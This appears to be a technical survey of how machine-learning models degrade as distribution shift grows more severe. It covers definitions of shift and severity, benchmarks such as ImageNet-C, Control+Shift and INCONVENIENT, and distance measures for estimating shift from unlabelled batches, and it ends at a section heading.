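# Measuring How Models Degrade as Distribution Shift Grows More Severe

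## Shift, severity and graceful degradation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers build a machine-learning model and the data the model later receives. A model's accuracy on new examples from the same source as its training data is usually a fair guide to its future accuracy, but becomes less reliable as the source changes. Some changes have almost no effect on accuracy, while others leave the model no better than guessing. A single score on one shifted test set therefore gives little idea of how much shift the model can tolerate. Severity-stratified evaluation addresses this by scoring the model separately at several levels of shift, from none to extreme, and comparing the results.

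### Reference data, batches and kinds of shift

Evaluators must measure shift against a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that labels microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal. They used images from three hospitals as the reference because evaluators typically cannot access the training set of a commercial medical model. Choosing different hospitals could have changed the measured severity of the shift for the same test images.

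Evaluators cannot infer a distribution from a single image, and accuracy on one image is either 0 or 100 percent. They therefore score test examples in groups, called batches, and give each batch one severity value. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, whose scanners differed from the one at the reference sites.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any case in which the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y differs between training and test data. This distribution can be factored as P(y | x)P(x) or P(x | y)P(y), and the common kinds of shift each change one factor and leave the other unchanged.

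Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

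Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used on mail that is only 10 percent spam, though the content of the spam is the same.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the name for the same drink varies by region.

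Terms for these shifts vary. "Prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" both mean label shift, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as other terms for concept shift. Different kinds of shift can also occur together. For example, a new hospital may bring both a new scanner and sicker patients. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observed that researchers usually set such combinations aside because they were rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Guan and Zhou excluded one such combination by using batches in which half the images showed tumour, so a change in how common tumours were could not explain their results.

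### What "severity" can mean

Researchers use the word "severity" for three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Set severity is the amount of shift the evaluator chooses to apply, so it doesn't have to be estimated. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps, raising the noise's standard deviation by 0.08 of the pixel range each time. They numbered the test sets from 0 (clean) to 10 (noisiest), and require only that these numbers rank the sets by severity. Level 4 need not be twice as severe as level 2, and level 4 of noise is not measured in the same unit as level 4 of rotation.

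Most shifted data come with no such setting. Estimated severity is a number the evaluator computes from the data, usually as a distance between a batch and a sample from the reference distribution. Many of these distances can be computed from the inputs alone, which helps when labels are slow or expensive to get.

Harm is a model's performance on reference data minus its performance on the shifted batch. If accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, the harm is 10 points; if it rises from 90 to 93 percent, the harm is −3 points. Measuring harm directly requires labels. Harm depends on both the model and the batch, so the same batch can greatly reduce one model's performance without affecting another's.

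More severe shift sometimes does more harm, though this is not guaranteed. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), which tests detectors of impairments in radio signals, generated a new test set at each preset severity and found that the loss relative to reference data grew with severity.

A larger input shift does not necessarily do more harm, as results from the two extra hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study show. Guan and Zhou divided each batch's distance from the reference by the distance typical of batches from the reference hospitals, so a score of 1 means ordinary variation. On the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each image feature normally varies, one hospital scored about 130 and the other about 270. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25 at the nearer hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the farther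 one. Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it captures how different the images look, but not whether the difference pushes them towards the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Two hospitals are too few to establish a trend between distance and harm.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) draws the same distinction for models of tabular data, using benign shifts in income and hospital-readmission records as evidence. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) found the opposite mismatch in traffic forecasting, where the shift with the smallest distance in its dataset did the most harm.

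Distances over inputs also miss pure concept shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat". The distance between old and new inputs is zero, yet a perfect classifier's accuracy falls from 100 percent to 0. Milder versions are realistic. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* points out that, after 2020, certain patchy patterns in a chest X-ray might be labeled COVID-19 pneumonia instead of bacterial pneumonia.

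The severity an evaluator sets can also fail to match the harm done, because a model may hardly depend on what the evaluator changes. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) varied class balance and input noise separately in the training data, then scored every model on the same unshifted test set. Class imbalance lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average across the range tested, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 lowered it by about 20 points. A distance computed only on the labels would have ranked class imbalance as the more severe shift, since input noise doesn't change the class balance.

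Harm is also an incomplete measure because it compares a model with its own performance on reference data, which may be well below the best possible performance on the new data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a label-shift example in which the inputs of two classes form mirror-image bell curves on either side of zero. A model trained on equal numbers of each class puts its boundary at zero and has the same error rate on both. When one class grows to 80 percent of the data, the model's accuracy therefore stays the same, and the harm is zero. But the best boundary has moved, and a model that used the new boundary would score higher.

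### Graceful degradation in machines and in models

Decades earlier, designers of fault-tolerant computers faced the related problem of keeping a system useful after part of it had stopped working. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a military computer made of interchangeable processors, memories and input-output units. The failure of any part disabled a conventional single machine, but the D825 could lose a module and continue normal operation, "perhaps at a reduced rate". Ten years later, Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues (1972), in *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*, surveyed such systems. They described the computers of US air traffic control as "gracefully deconfigurable", and used a questionnaire to ask designers, among many other things, how performance might degrade in operation.

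Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, tried to make graceful degradation measurable. They define a system's utility as the benefit its users get from it, and say the system degrades gracefully if failures of its parts reduce that utility gradually. A "brittle" system is the opposite extreme, where any one failure reduces utility to zero. In their elevator example, if the software that dispatches the car fails, the drive controller falls back on stopping at every floor, which is slow but still gets people where they are going.

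Under distribution shift, no component of a learned model fails. Its parameters stay the same, from day to night for example, while its inputs move further from the reference. Graceful degradation still means partial service under increasing stress instead of total failure, as it does in fault-tolerant computing, and the reason for wanting it is also the same. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) note in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* that a fault-tolerant system is correct only under assumptions about failures, typically a limit on how many happen at once. They propose graceful degradation as a complement for when those assumptions are false. A test score depends on a similar assumption, that future data will resemble the test data.

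The analogy fails in one respect, which makes degradation harder to detect in models. Shelton and Koopman assume that a broken component goes silent, so the rest of the system can quickly detect the loss. They exclude components that send wrong but well-formed output. A classifier under shift produces this kind of output, since it gives every image a label in the usual format, however unfamiliar the image. No missing signal alerts the operator, so someone has to measure how well the classifier still works.

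### Reading a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots a model's performance against severity. For a learned model, graceful degradation means the curve falls gradually as severity rises, without a sudden drop. The curve's level is the performance at a given severity, and its slope is the performance lost per unit of severity. A sudden drop occurs when one step in severity lowers performance far more than the steps before it.

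Sudden drops do occur in practice. Li and colleagues trained small networks in the ordinary way, and the best performers at noise level 4 averaged 77.8 percent at that level, 47.7 percent at level 5 and 26.5 percent at level 6, so a test that stopped at level 4 would have missed most of the fall.

Take two invented models and five severity levels, where level 0 means no shift and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

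| Severity level | Model A | Model B | Harm to A | Harm to B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 76 | 0 | 0 | +14 |
| 1 | 88 | 74 | 2 | 2 | +14 |
| 2 | 80 | 71 | 10 | 5 | +9 |
| 3 | 60 | 67 | 30 | 9 | −7 |
| 4 | 32 | 62 | 58 | 14 | −30 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

Both models average 70. Model A is better up to level 2 and worse from level 3, trailing by 30 points at the most severe level. An evaluator who tested only at level 2 would pick A, one who tested only at level 4 would pick B, and one who looked only at the average could not choose between them.

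A starts with the higher score but declines more steeply overall. It loses 2, 8, 20 and 28 points over successive steps, while B loses 2, 3, 4 and 5. A's decline has no single abrupt drop, but few people would call it graceful, since A finishes with about 36 percent of its original score and B keeps about 82 percent. Both models lose 2 points between level 0 and level 1, so a trial under mild shift would not reveal how much they differ at higher levels.

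B is steadier than A but does worse on ordinary data. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, point out that a classifier that degrades gracefully may be preferable to one that fails suddenly, even if its overall performance is lower. Whether B is preferable here depends on how often severe shift occurs. The plain average weights every level equally, which assumes that two batches in five come from level 3 or 4. If only one batch in ten does, and levels 0 to 2 are equally common, as are levels 3 and 4, then A averages 82 and B about 73.

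Dünkel and colleagues also record each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which the model gets it wrong. If every example the model fails on stays wrong at higher severities, A's last step means that 28 of every 100 examples have their failure point at level 4.

Slopes and sudden drops depend on how the severity levels are spaced. If the evaluator added three levels between 3 and 4, A's 28-point drop might become four drops of 7 points, though B would still lead at both of the original levels. When severity is estimated, the distance formula determines the spacing, which can be very uneven. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports an example in which a distance of 0.02 meant a 12 percent change from the training distribution, while a distance six times as large only doubled that change. On such an axis, a model that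 lost accuracy in proportion to the change would show a sharp early drop and then a long, shallow decline.

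## Setting severity by construction

An evaluator who creates a shift also sets its severity, and so knows the order of the severity levels before running any model on the data. Evaluators have done this by damaging test images, by generating new images progressively less like the training images, and by biasing the training sample while leaving the test data unchanged.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, long the standard benchmark of this kind, tests image classifiers on damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and four blur the image as poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion or zooming would. Another four imitate snow, frost,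 fog and changes in brightness. The remaining four are digital corruptions that alter contrast, stretch the image elastically, pixelate it or apply JPEG compression. Each program runs at five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions, and every damaged image keeps its original label.

Damage varies slightly between images at the same severity level, as it does outside the laboratory. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

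Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for choosing the five levels, and say only that the corruptions range from "negligible to pulverizing". Level 3 of fog is therefore more severe than level 2 of fog, but it is not necessarily equal in severity to level 3 of brightness. They note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and they adjust for this by dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012.

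Different corruptions at the same severity level can differ widely in difficulty. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 percent of undamaged images. Averaged over the five levels, its error rises to 56.5 percent under brightness changes and 92.3 percent under impulse noise.

Renumbering the levels would not solve the problem, because the ranking of corruptions by difficulty changes from one model to another. AlexNet's average error is slightly higher on contrast changes (85.3 percent) than on glass blur (82.6 percent). For ResNet-50, a later network, the error rates calculated from its published ratios to AlexNet are about 61 percent for contrast and 74 percent for glass blur. A scale that made the two corruptions equally hard for AlexNet would leave glass blur much harder for ResNet-50.

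An evaluator can also set severity levels by how much the image changes. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, did so with two standard measures of how similar a damaged image is to its original, though they also considered classification accuracy when setting the top level. They tested models that classify images through human-readable concepts, using four ImageNet-C corruptions and six new ones that imitate sensor faults. The corruptions still differed greatly in difficulty. At level 5 on ImageNet, one model scored 5 percent under Gaussian noise and 47 percent when patches of the image were masked. Masking was the mildest corruption for that model on ImageNet, but fog was the mildest on a dataset of bird photographs.

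### Control+Shift

Damaged photographs have a known severity but often look artificial. Photographs from a new place avoid that problem, but the severity of their shift is unknown. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, tried to get both realism and a known severity by using a generative model, a network that turns a set of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. An evaluator can't easily say which region of all possible photographs a dataset covers, but can choose exactly which region of latent codes to draw from.

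Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift by how much of the test region lies outside the training region. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce or, if it reaches everywhere, the set that holds 99 percent of its mass. The intensity is then

I = 1 − |supp(p_train) ∩ supp(p_shift)| / |supp(p_shift)|

If the training region covers three quarters of the test region, the intensity is 0.25. The formula ignores how densely each distribution fills its region, so a test set concentrated in a part of the training region where training data is rare would have an intensity of 0. Friedman and Chowers accept this simplification because, they argue, large image datasets are diverse and contain little repetition.

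Friedman and Chowers built three kinds of shift. In the "extend" shift, the training codes come from half of a sphere, and the test region grows past its edge, up to the full sphere. At the full sphere, half of the test region is new and the intensity is 0.5. In the "overlap" shift, the test region is also a half-sphere, which rotates away from the training half; a quarter turn again gives an intensity of 0.5. The "truncation" shift multiplies the codes by a growing factor, pushing them further from the centre. They generated images resembling CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and images from ten ImageNet classes.

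Every classifier in the study lost accuracy steadily as intensity rose, even though the images hardly looked different to a person. Truncation reduced accuracy the most. Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised initial accuracy and made the decline less steep, but accuracy still fell by around 10 percent on the shifted data. Among the architectures compared on the overlap shift, those with stronger built-in assumptions about images held up better.

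The most informative experiment varied the training set of a small ResNet. Doubling the number of images made almost no difference to its robustness, but drawing them from the whole latent space eliminated the drop in performance. The classifier had degraded because its training images covered only part of the space, and more images from the same part could not fix that. The result also serves as a control on the method, because if the rotated regions had simply contained worse images, the classifier trained on the whole space should have struggled there too.

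Friedman and Chowers then plotted the loss of accuracy against the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image. The relation was close to a straight line, with a gentler slope for models trained with augmentation. This is encouraging for estimated severity, though one generator produced all the shifts. In the pathology study by Guan and Zhou, however, performance did not drop at all on data from the hospital farther from the reference.

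### INCONVENIENT

ImageNet-C and Control+Shift compare one trained model's scores on different test sets. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the test data fixed and varies the training data. It studies convenience samples, which are data collected because they were easy to get, such as the records of a single hospital. The reference distribution is the population, and the training sample departs from it. Harm is therefore a method's score when trained on representative data minus the same method's score when trained on the biased sample, with both measured on the same test set.

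The benchmark uses 200 data tables, of which 80 are for regression, 39 for binary classification and 81 for multiclass classification. Each biased sample distorts the apparent relation between a chosen feature and the target.

1. Split the table into a training pool and a test set of equal size. Fit a linear model to the pool, or a logistic model if the task is classification, and record the coefficient of each feature.
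2. Choose a feature and a distortion. Amplifying means making its coefficient exceed the original by a factor between 1.15 and 5. Weakening means shrinking it below a fraction of its original size, between 0.2 and 0.9. Flipping means reversing its sign.
3. Score every example in the pool by how strongly it would pull the coefficient in the desired direction. The score multiplies the model's error on that example by the value of the feature, with a sign for the direction. Suppose the model predicts house prices from floor area. A large house that sold for more than predicted pulls the coefficient for area upwards, so it ranks high when the aim is to amplify.
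4. Start with the highest-scoring examples, up to a minimum fraction of the pool. Fit the model again and check whether the coefficient has moved far enough. If it hasn't, add the next examples in the ranking, a tenth as many as in the initial set, and repeat. With a pool of 1,000 and a minimum fraction of 0.1, the search starts at 100 examples and grows by 10 at a time.
5. Stop when the coefficient meets the target. If the whole pool runs out first, discard the attempt as infeasible.

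Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained seven methods on the resulting samples, including boosted decision trees, random forests and neural networks. On average, training on a biased sample lowered AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on classification tasks. On regression tasks, it lowered R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, by 0.35 to 0.45. The methods could not detect the bias because their tuning data came from the same biased sample.

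Those averages cover 6,489 classification shifts and 8,970 regression shifts, which together make up the benchmark's total of about 15,500 shifted training sets. The number of distinct sets may be much smaller. The retained sets listed for each classification method add up to almost exactly 6,489, so the count appears to include the same training set once for every method it harmed.

#### Which controls worked

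The benchmark has three severity controls: the minimum fraction of the pool, the importance of the distorted feature, and the size of the change to its coefficient. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues judged a control useful if harm rose or fell consistently with it and if its settings covered a wide range of difficulty. They ran this test on 27 datasets, 20 for regression and 7 for binary classification, because many others could not produce a feasible shift at every setting.

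The minimum fraction passed. Performance dropped most at a fraction of 0.1, by 0.09 to 0.23 in R² and 0.08 to 0.12 in AUC, and the drop shrank for every method as the fraction grew. Feature importance, measured by correlation with the target, also passed. Distorting one of the most important features lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29 and AUC by 0.07 to 0.11, while distorting one of the least important lowered R² by less than 0.07 and AUC by less than 0.04.

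Coefficient size did not reliably control how much harm a shift did, although it is the control that sounds most like severity. In regression, harm generally rose as amplification grew, but milder weakening did not consistently do less harm and sometimes did more. In classification, milder weakening did less harm fairly consistently, but harm showed no clear trend as amplification grew.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suspect that side effects are the cause, because examples that move one coefficient tend to move others. To measure this, they treated the untargeted coefficients as a vector and divided the length of its change by its original length. In regression, the median change was 26 percent for amplifying, 61 percent for weakening and 55 percent for flipping. In classification it was 109, 107 and 104 percent, so the unintended change was typically larger than the original coefficients.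 They present this as realistic, since real sampling bias also spreads through related features. It may well be, but "amplified by 3" then describes only a small part of what happened to the training set.

Lowering the minimum fraction allows a more biased sample, but also a smaller one, and a model trained on a tenth of the data would usually do worse even if that tenth were random. The comparison model trains on the ordinary training half. Training it on a random subset the same size as the biased sample would have separated the effect of bias from the effect of having less data.

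#### What the filter removes

After measuring harm, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues deleted every training set that harmed a method by less than 0.1. This makes sense for a benchmark that is meant to be hard, but it changes what readers can learn from the severity levels. For example, if nine of ten training sets at a mild setting each caused harm of 0.02 and the tenth caused 0.20, the average harm would be 0.038. After the filter, only the tenth would remain, and the average would be 0.20.

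The published results show signs of this. The table gives two series in which the procedure weakened the most important features. A larger minimum fraction means a milder setting.

| Minimum fraction | CatBoost, two classes: sets kept | Mean harm (AUC) | XGBoost, several classes: sets kept | Mean harm (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.182 | 220 | 0.264 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.152 | 82 | 0.220 |
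| 0.5 | 17 | 0.128 | 37 | 0.266 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.139 | 15 | 0.284 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.113 | none | – |

The rows describe different collections of datasets, so the column can't be read as a degradation curve. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, seems to degrade more at 0.7 than at 0.1, but only 15 sets remain at 0.7, against 220 at 0.1, and those 15 were included because they did at least 0.1 of harm. The number of sets falls partly because some shifts were infeasible to begin with.

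The retained sets exclude every case where a method's performance holds steady or improves under a shift, so the design removes the flat part of a curve. Methods are also harder to compare because their averages cover different sets. At the harshest setting for the two-class tasks, 103 sets remain for LightGBM and 56 for logistic regression. If a method resists a particular shift, that shift drops out of its average, so the average doesn't reflect that resistance.

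Another rule removed sets in which a larger coefficient change did no more harm than an existing set. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues considered these sets redundant, but they are evidence for studying severity because they show where the control stopped working. Deleting them makes the control look more consistent than it was.

The test of the three controls seems not to have used the main filter. Some of its average harms are below 0.04, which would be impossible if every set had a harm of at least 0.1. The finding that two of the controls work is therefore more reliable than a curve drawn from the filtered benchmark would be.

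### Checks for a severity control

A severity control should put its levels in the right order. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues test this by checking whether harm rises with the setting. That is useful evidence but too strict as a definition, because noise with a larger standard deviation is more severe even for a model that has learned to ignore noise. It is safer to confirm the order from the construction itself, or from a measure that doesn't involve the models under test, and then to look at harm across several models. If harm rises and falls irregularly for all of them as the setting increases, as it did with coefficient size, something besides the intended shift is probably changing.

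The levels should also range from almost no effect to near failure, though benchmark designers differ on where to stop. Zhang and colleagues kept their top level above chance, because further damage can't be measured once a model is guessing. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) set the top level of *LAION-C*, a newer set of distorted images, at a point where either people or a standard vision model were guessing, which left room for better models to improve. They spaced the lower levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. This spacing gives good resolution, but it is also part of the reason curves on this benchmark are smooth, so a smooth curve is only weak evidence of graceful degradation.

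A severity range can go out of date as training data changes. Huge collections of web images already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so ImageNet-C is much less of a shift for models trained on them than for models trained on ImageNet alone. In the 16-class version of ImageNet-C that Li, Klein and colleagues used, scores level off, while the same models remain widely spread on LAION-C. The severity level describes what the evaluator did to the image, but how far that moves the image from the reference distribution depends on the model's training data.

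Labels must stay correct at every severity level, or label errors will be counted as model errors. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Friedman and Chowers assume that labels stay correct under their shifts, but they usually dropped the strongest truncation level for ImageNet because the generator's images had visible defects.

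Human testing is a more direct check. Li, Klein and colleagues removed ambiguous images by hand, then had 19 people classify distorted images in 11,400 trials. If people still name the object correctly, the label is clearly sound. Failures are harder to interpret because the best models now match or beat the best human participants on these images, so an object that people can't recognise may still be recognisable to a model.

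Finally, a control should change little besides the intended shift, and the evaluator should measure what else it changes. In ImageNet-C, for example, Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. An evaluator can isolate that effect by saving undamaged images the same way and using them as level 0. The side effects in INCONVENIENT are far larger, and no such simple baseline removes them, because the same selection of examples causes both the intended change and the others.

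### What set severity buys, and what it costs

When evaluators set the severity themselves, they don't have to estimate it, and they can show a model the same image at every level. A fall in accuracy then can't be due to harder objects appearing at the higher levels. Using the same images throughout also makes it possible to record a failure point for each image, as Dünkel and colleagues do. The original labels can be reused without relabeling, and anyone with the code can repeat the test or add levels between the existing ones.

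The drawback is that real shifts may not resemble the ones an evaluator knows how to make. This problem has grown as training sets have expanded. To create images unlike those in web-scale training sets, Li, Klein and colleagues used deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They offer these as a proxy for unforeseen challenges, but their benchmark can't show whether a model that handles mosaics will also handle images from a new hospital scanner.

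INCONVENIENT has a similar weakness, although its subject is realistic. A hospital's patients differ from the population because of where people live and who gets referred, but the greedy procedure picks examples by how far they depart from a fitted model's predictions and keeps only the samples that do substantial harm. Its results show that a biased sample can cause large errors in standard methods, but not how large the errors from an ordinary convenience sample would be.

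The levels also don't indicate how often each severity occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their real-world frequency. But ImageNet-C has no measurements of those frequencies and gives each of its five levels the same number of images. An evaluator would have to estimate realistic weights from data with naturally occurring shifts.

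## Estimating severity from unlabelled batches

When a hospital buys a new scanner, nobody chooses how much the new images will differ from the old ones, so evaluators have to estimate the severity of the shift. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a reference sample from the distribution against which to measure shift.
2. Choose a representation, the list of numbers that will stand for each example. It can be the raw input, the output of a frozen encoder (a network trained earlier on other data and left unchanged), or the internal features of the model under test.
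3. Compute a distance between the batch and the reference sample in that representation.
4. Estimate the noise floor, the distance that the same calculation gives for two samples from the same distribution. Subtract it from the result or report it alongside.

### The reference sample and the representation

The reference sample should consist of examples the model did not train on. A network is often more confident on examples it has seen, so comparing a batch with the training data would make that difference look like shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shift in images. They fitted their representations to the training set but compared the test set with a separate validation set.

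Raw inputs keep all the information, but a distance over pixels gives as much weight to the background as to the object. A frozen encoder reduces an image to a few hundred numbers that tend to reflect its content, and it gives every model under test the same severity axis. A model's own features show what that model responds to, but using them gives each model its own axis, so an evaluator cannot compare two models' degradation curves level by level.

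Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, used frozen encoders for both images and scientific papers. One of their measures is the normalised mean shift:

d = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖ / √tr(Σ_P)

Here P is the reference distribution, Q is the batch's distribution, μ is the average representation, and tr(Σ_P) is the total variance of the reference features. The measure d is how far the average has moved relative to the spread of the reference examples. On small images with five set levels of added brightness, d rose with each level, so the estimated severity ranked the levels correctly. But d cannot detect changes that leave the average the same, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the displacement of the mean alone may not describe severe or complex shifts.

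A representation can also hide a shift completely. Rabanser and colleagues point out that many different inputs map to the same short list of numbers, so the inputs can change while the distribution of those numbers stays the same. They thought this unlikely unless someone designed the shift to evade detection.

### Five distances and their blind spots

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of examples whose value is at most x. Then

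D = max over x of |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

A D of 0.2 means that the shares of reference and batch examples below some cut-off differ by 20 percentage points. D can't exceed 1, and it doesn't measure how far values have moved. If every reference value is below 10 and every batch value is above 10, D is 1 whether the batch values are near 11 or near 1,000.

With many features, evaluators often keep only the largest D, so an irrelevant column can determine the result. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The researchers compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each later block. Two identifier columns gave a D of about 0.20 with or without an added shift, while the shift itself gave only about 0.06. The researchers could not tell whether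 the cause was the large number of distinct identifiers or the way they had sampled the rows. They recommend either removing such columns or sampling both sides in the same way.

The Wasserstein-1 distance uses the same two curves, but takes the whole area between them, as in the formula that *ThreadBench* (2026) gives:

W₁ = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of examples moved times the distance they move. If every value rises by 3, W₁ is 3. W₁ is in the feature's units, so recording weight in grams instead of kilograms makes it a thousand times larger unless the evaluator rescales the feature.

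KS and Wasserstein-1 miss changes in how features are related when they are applied to one feature at a time. Suppose older patients have higher blood pressure in the reference sample but not in the batch. If the distributions of age and blood pressure are each unchanged, both distances are zero. Pullu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which feature-by-feature KS did little better than chance on such shifts.

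Wasserstein-1 computed over all features jointly can detect such changes, but it needs far more data. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, quotes the known error rates for a sample of n examples as n^(−1/2) for one feature and n^(−1/D) for D features when D is above 2. At those rates, halving the error takes four times as many examples with one feature and about a thousand times as many with ten. Sliced Wasserstein, a variant that takes less computation, averages the one-dimensional distance over random directions. It underestimates a shift confined to a few directions, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to it.

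Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works from similarities between pairs of examples. A kernel k scores each pair, typically from near 1 for almost identical examples down to near 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ standing for two different reference examples, and y and y′ for two different batch examples,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when examples resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference between them. In practice it depends on the kernel's width, which sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. According to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), a common choice is the median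 distance between all pairs of examples. Recalculating the median for each batch changes the scale each time, giving more distant batches a wider kernel. With a fixed width, MMD² levels off once the samples are so far apart that the similarity between any example in one and any example in the other is near 0. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) adds that kernel-based tests lose power as the number of features grows.

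The Fréchet distance compares only averages and covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, give it as

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P) + tr(Σ_Q) − 2 tr((Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½)

The first term measures how far the average has moved. The rest measures changes in the features' spread and correlations. With a single feature, the rest is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A batch that has split into two clusters scores zero if its average and covariance still match those of a single-cluster reference.

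Evaluators can also train a classifier to tell reference examples from batch examples and see how well it does on held-out ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, applied this to recordings of test drives. With equal numbers from each side, they convert accuracy a into a severity:

2 × (a − ½), or 0 if a is below ½

For the best possible classifier, this severity equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. Apart from sampling error, a real classifier can't exceed that value, so its result is a lower bound. Accuracy was 53.3 percent when distinguishing drives from different weeks in one region, a severity of 0.067, and 66.5 percent when distinguishing drives from different regions in the same week, a severity of 0.33.

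The classifier misses any difference it fails to learn, and its accuracy, like the KS statistic, stops rising once the samples separate completely. It may also separate them by a trivial cue, such as a watermark. The severity estimate also depends on the representation. Lu and colleagues tried four versions of their encoder, and all four detected the shift under study, with accuracies between 53.9 and 55.8 percent. They call this stable, which is fair for detection, but the corresponding severities range from 0.08 to 0.12, so the highest is about 50 percent above the lowest.

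### Why a p-value is not a severity

A two-sample test turns a distance into a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. A low p-value is evidence that the distributions differ, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the p-value for a given difference also tends to fall as the samples grow.

Pullu and colleagues also reran part of *Failing Loudly*, and their results on noisy images show the effect of sample size. When every image had added noise, the median p-value of the feature-by-feature KS test was below 0.05 with 50 test images. Getting below 0.05 took 200 images when half of them had noise, and 10,000 when a tenth did. An evaluator who looked only at significance would treat noise in a tenth of 10,000 images like noise in all of 50.

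P-values from permutation tests also have a lower limit, so they can be the same for shifts of different severity. Lu and colleagues created a small, local shift and a large, general one, which their classifier detected with 53.1 and 64.9 percent accuracy. The classifier test gave a p-value of 0.012 for both shifts, and MMD and Wasserstein-1 gave 0.016 for both. These were the smallest values the tests could produce. A permutation test shuffles the examples between the two samples and counts how often the shuffled distance is as large as the real one. Lu and colleagues used between 60 and 80 shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is 1/81, or 0.012, with 80 shuffles and 1/61, or 0.016, with 60.

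A trivial shift can produce a very low p-value. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly further to the right, but the researchers judged this difference harmless after a follow-up check. *ThreadBench* uses tests to decide whether simulated discussions pass as real, and separately uses distances to describe how much they differ from real ones.

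### Which shifts the tests miss

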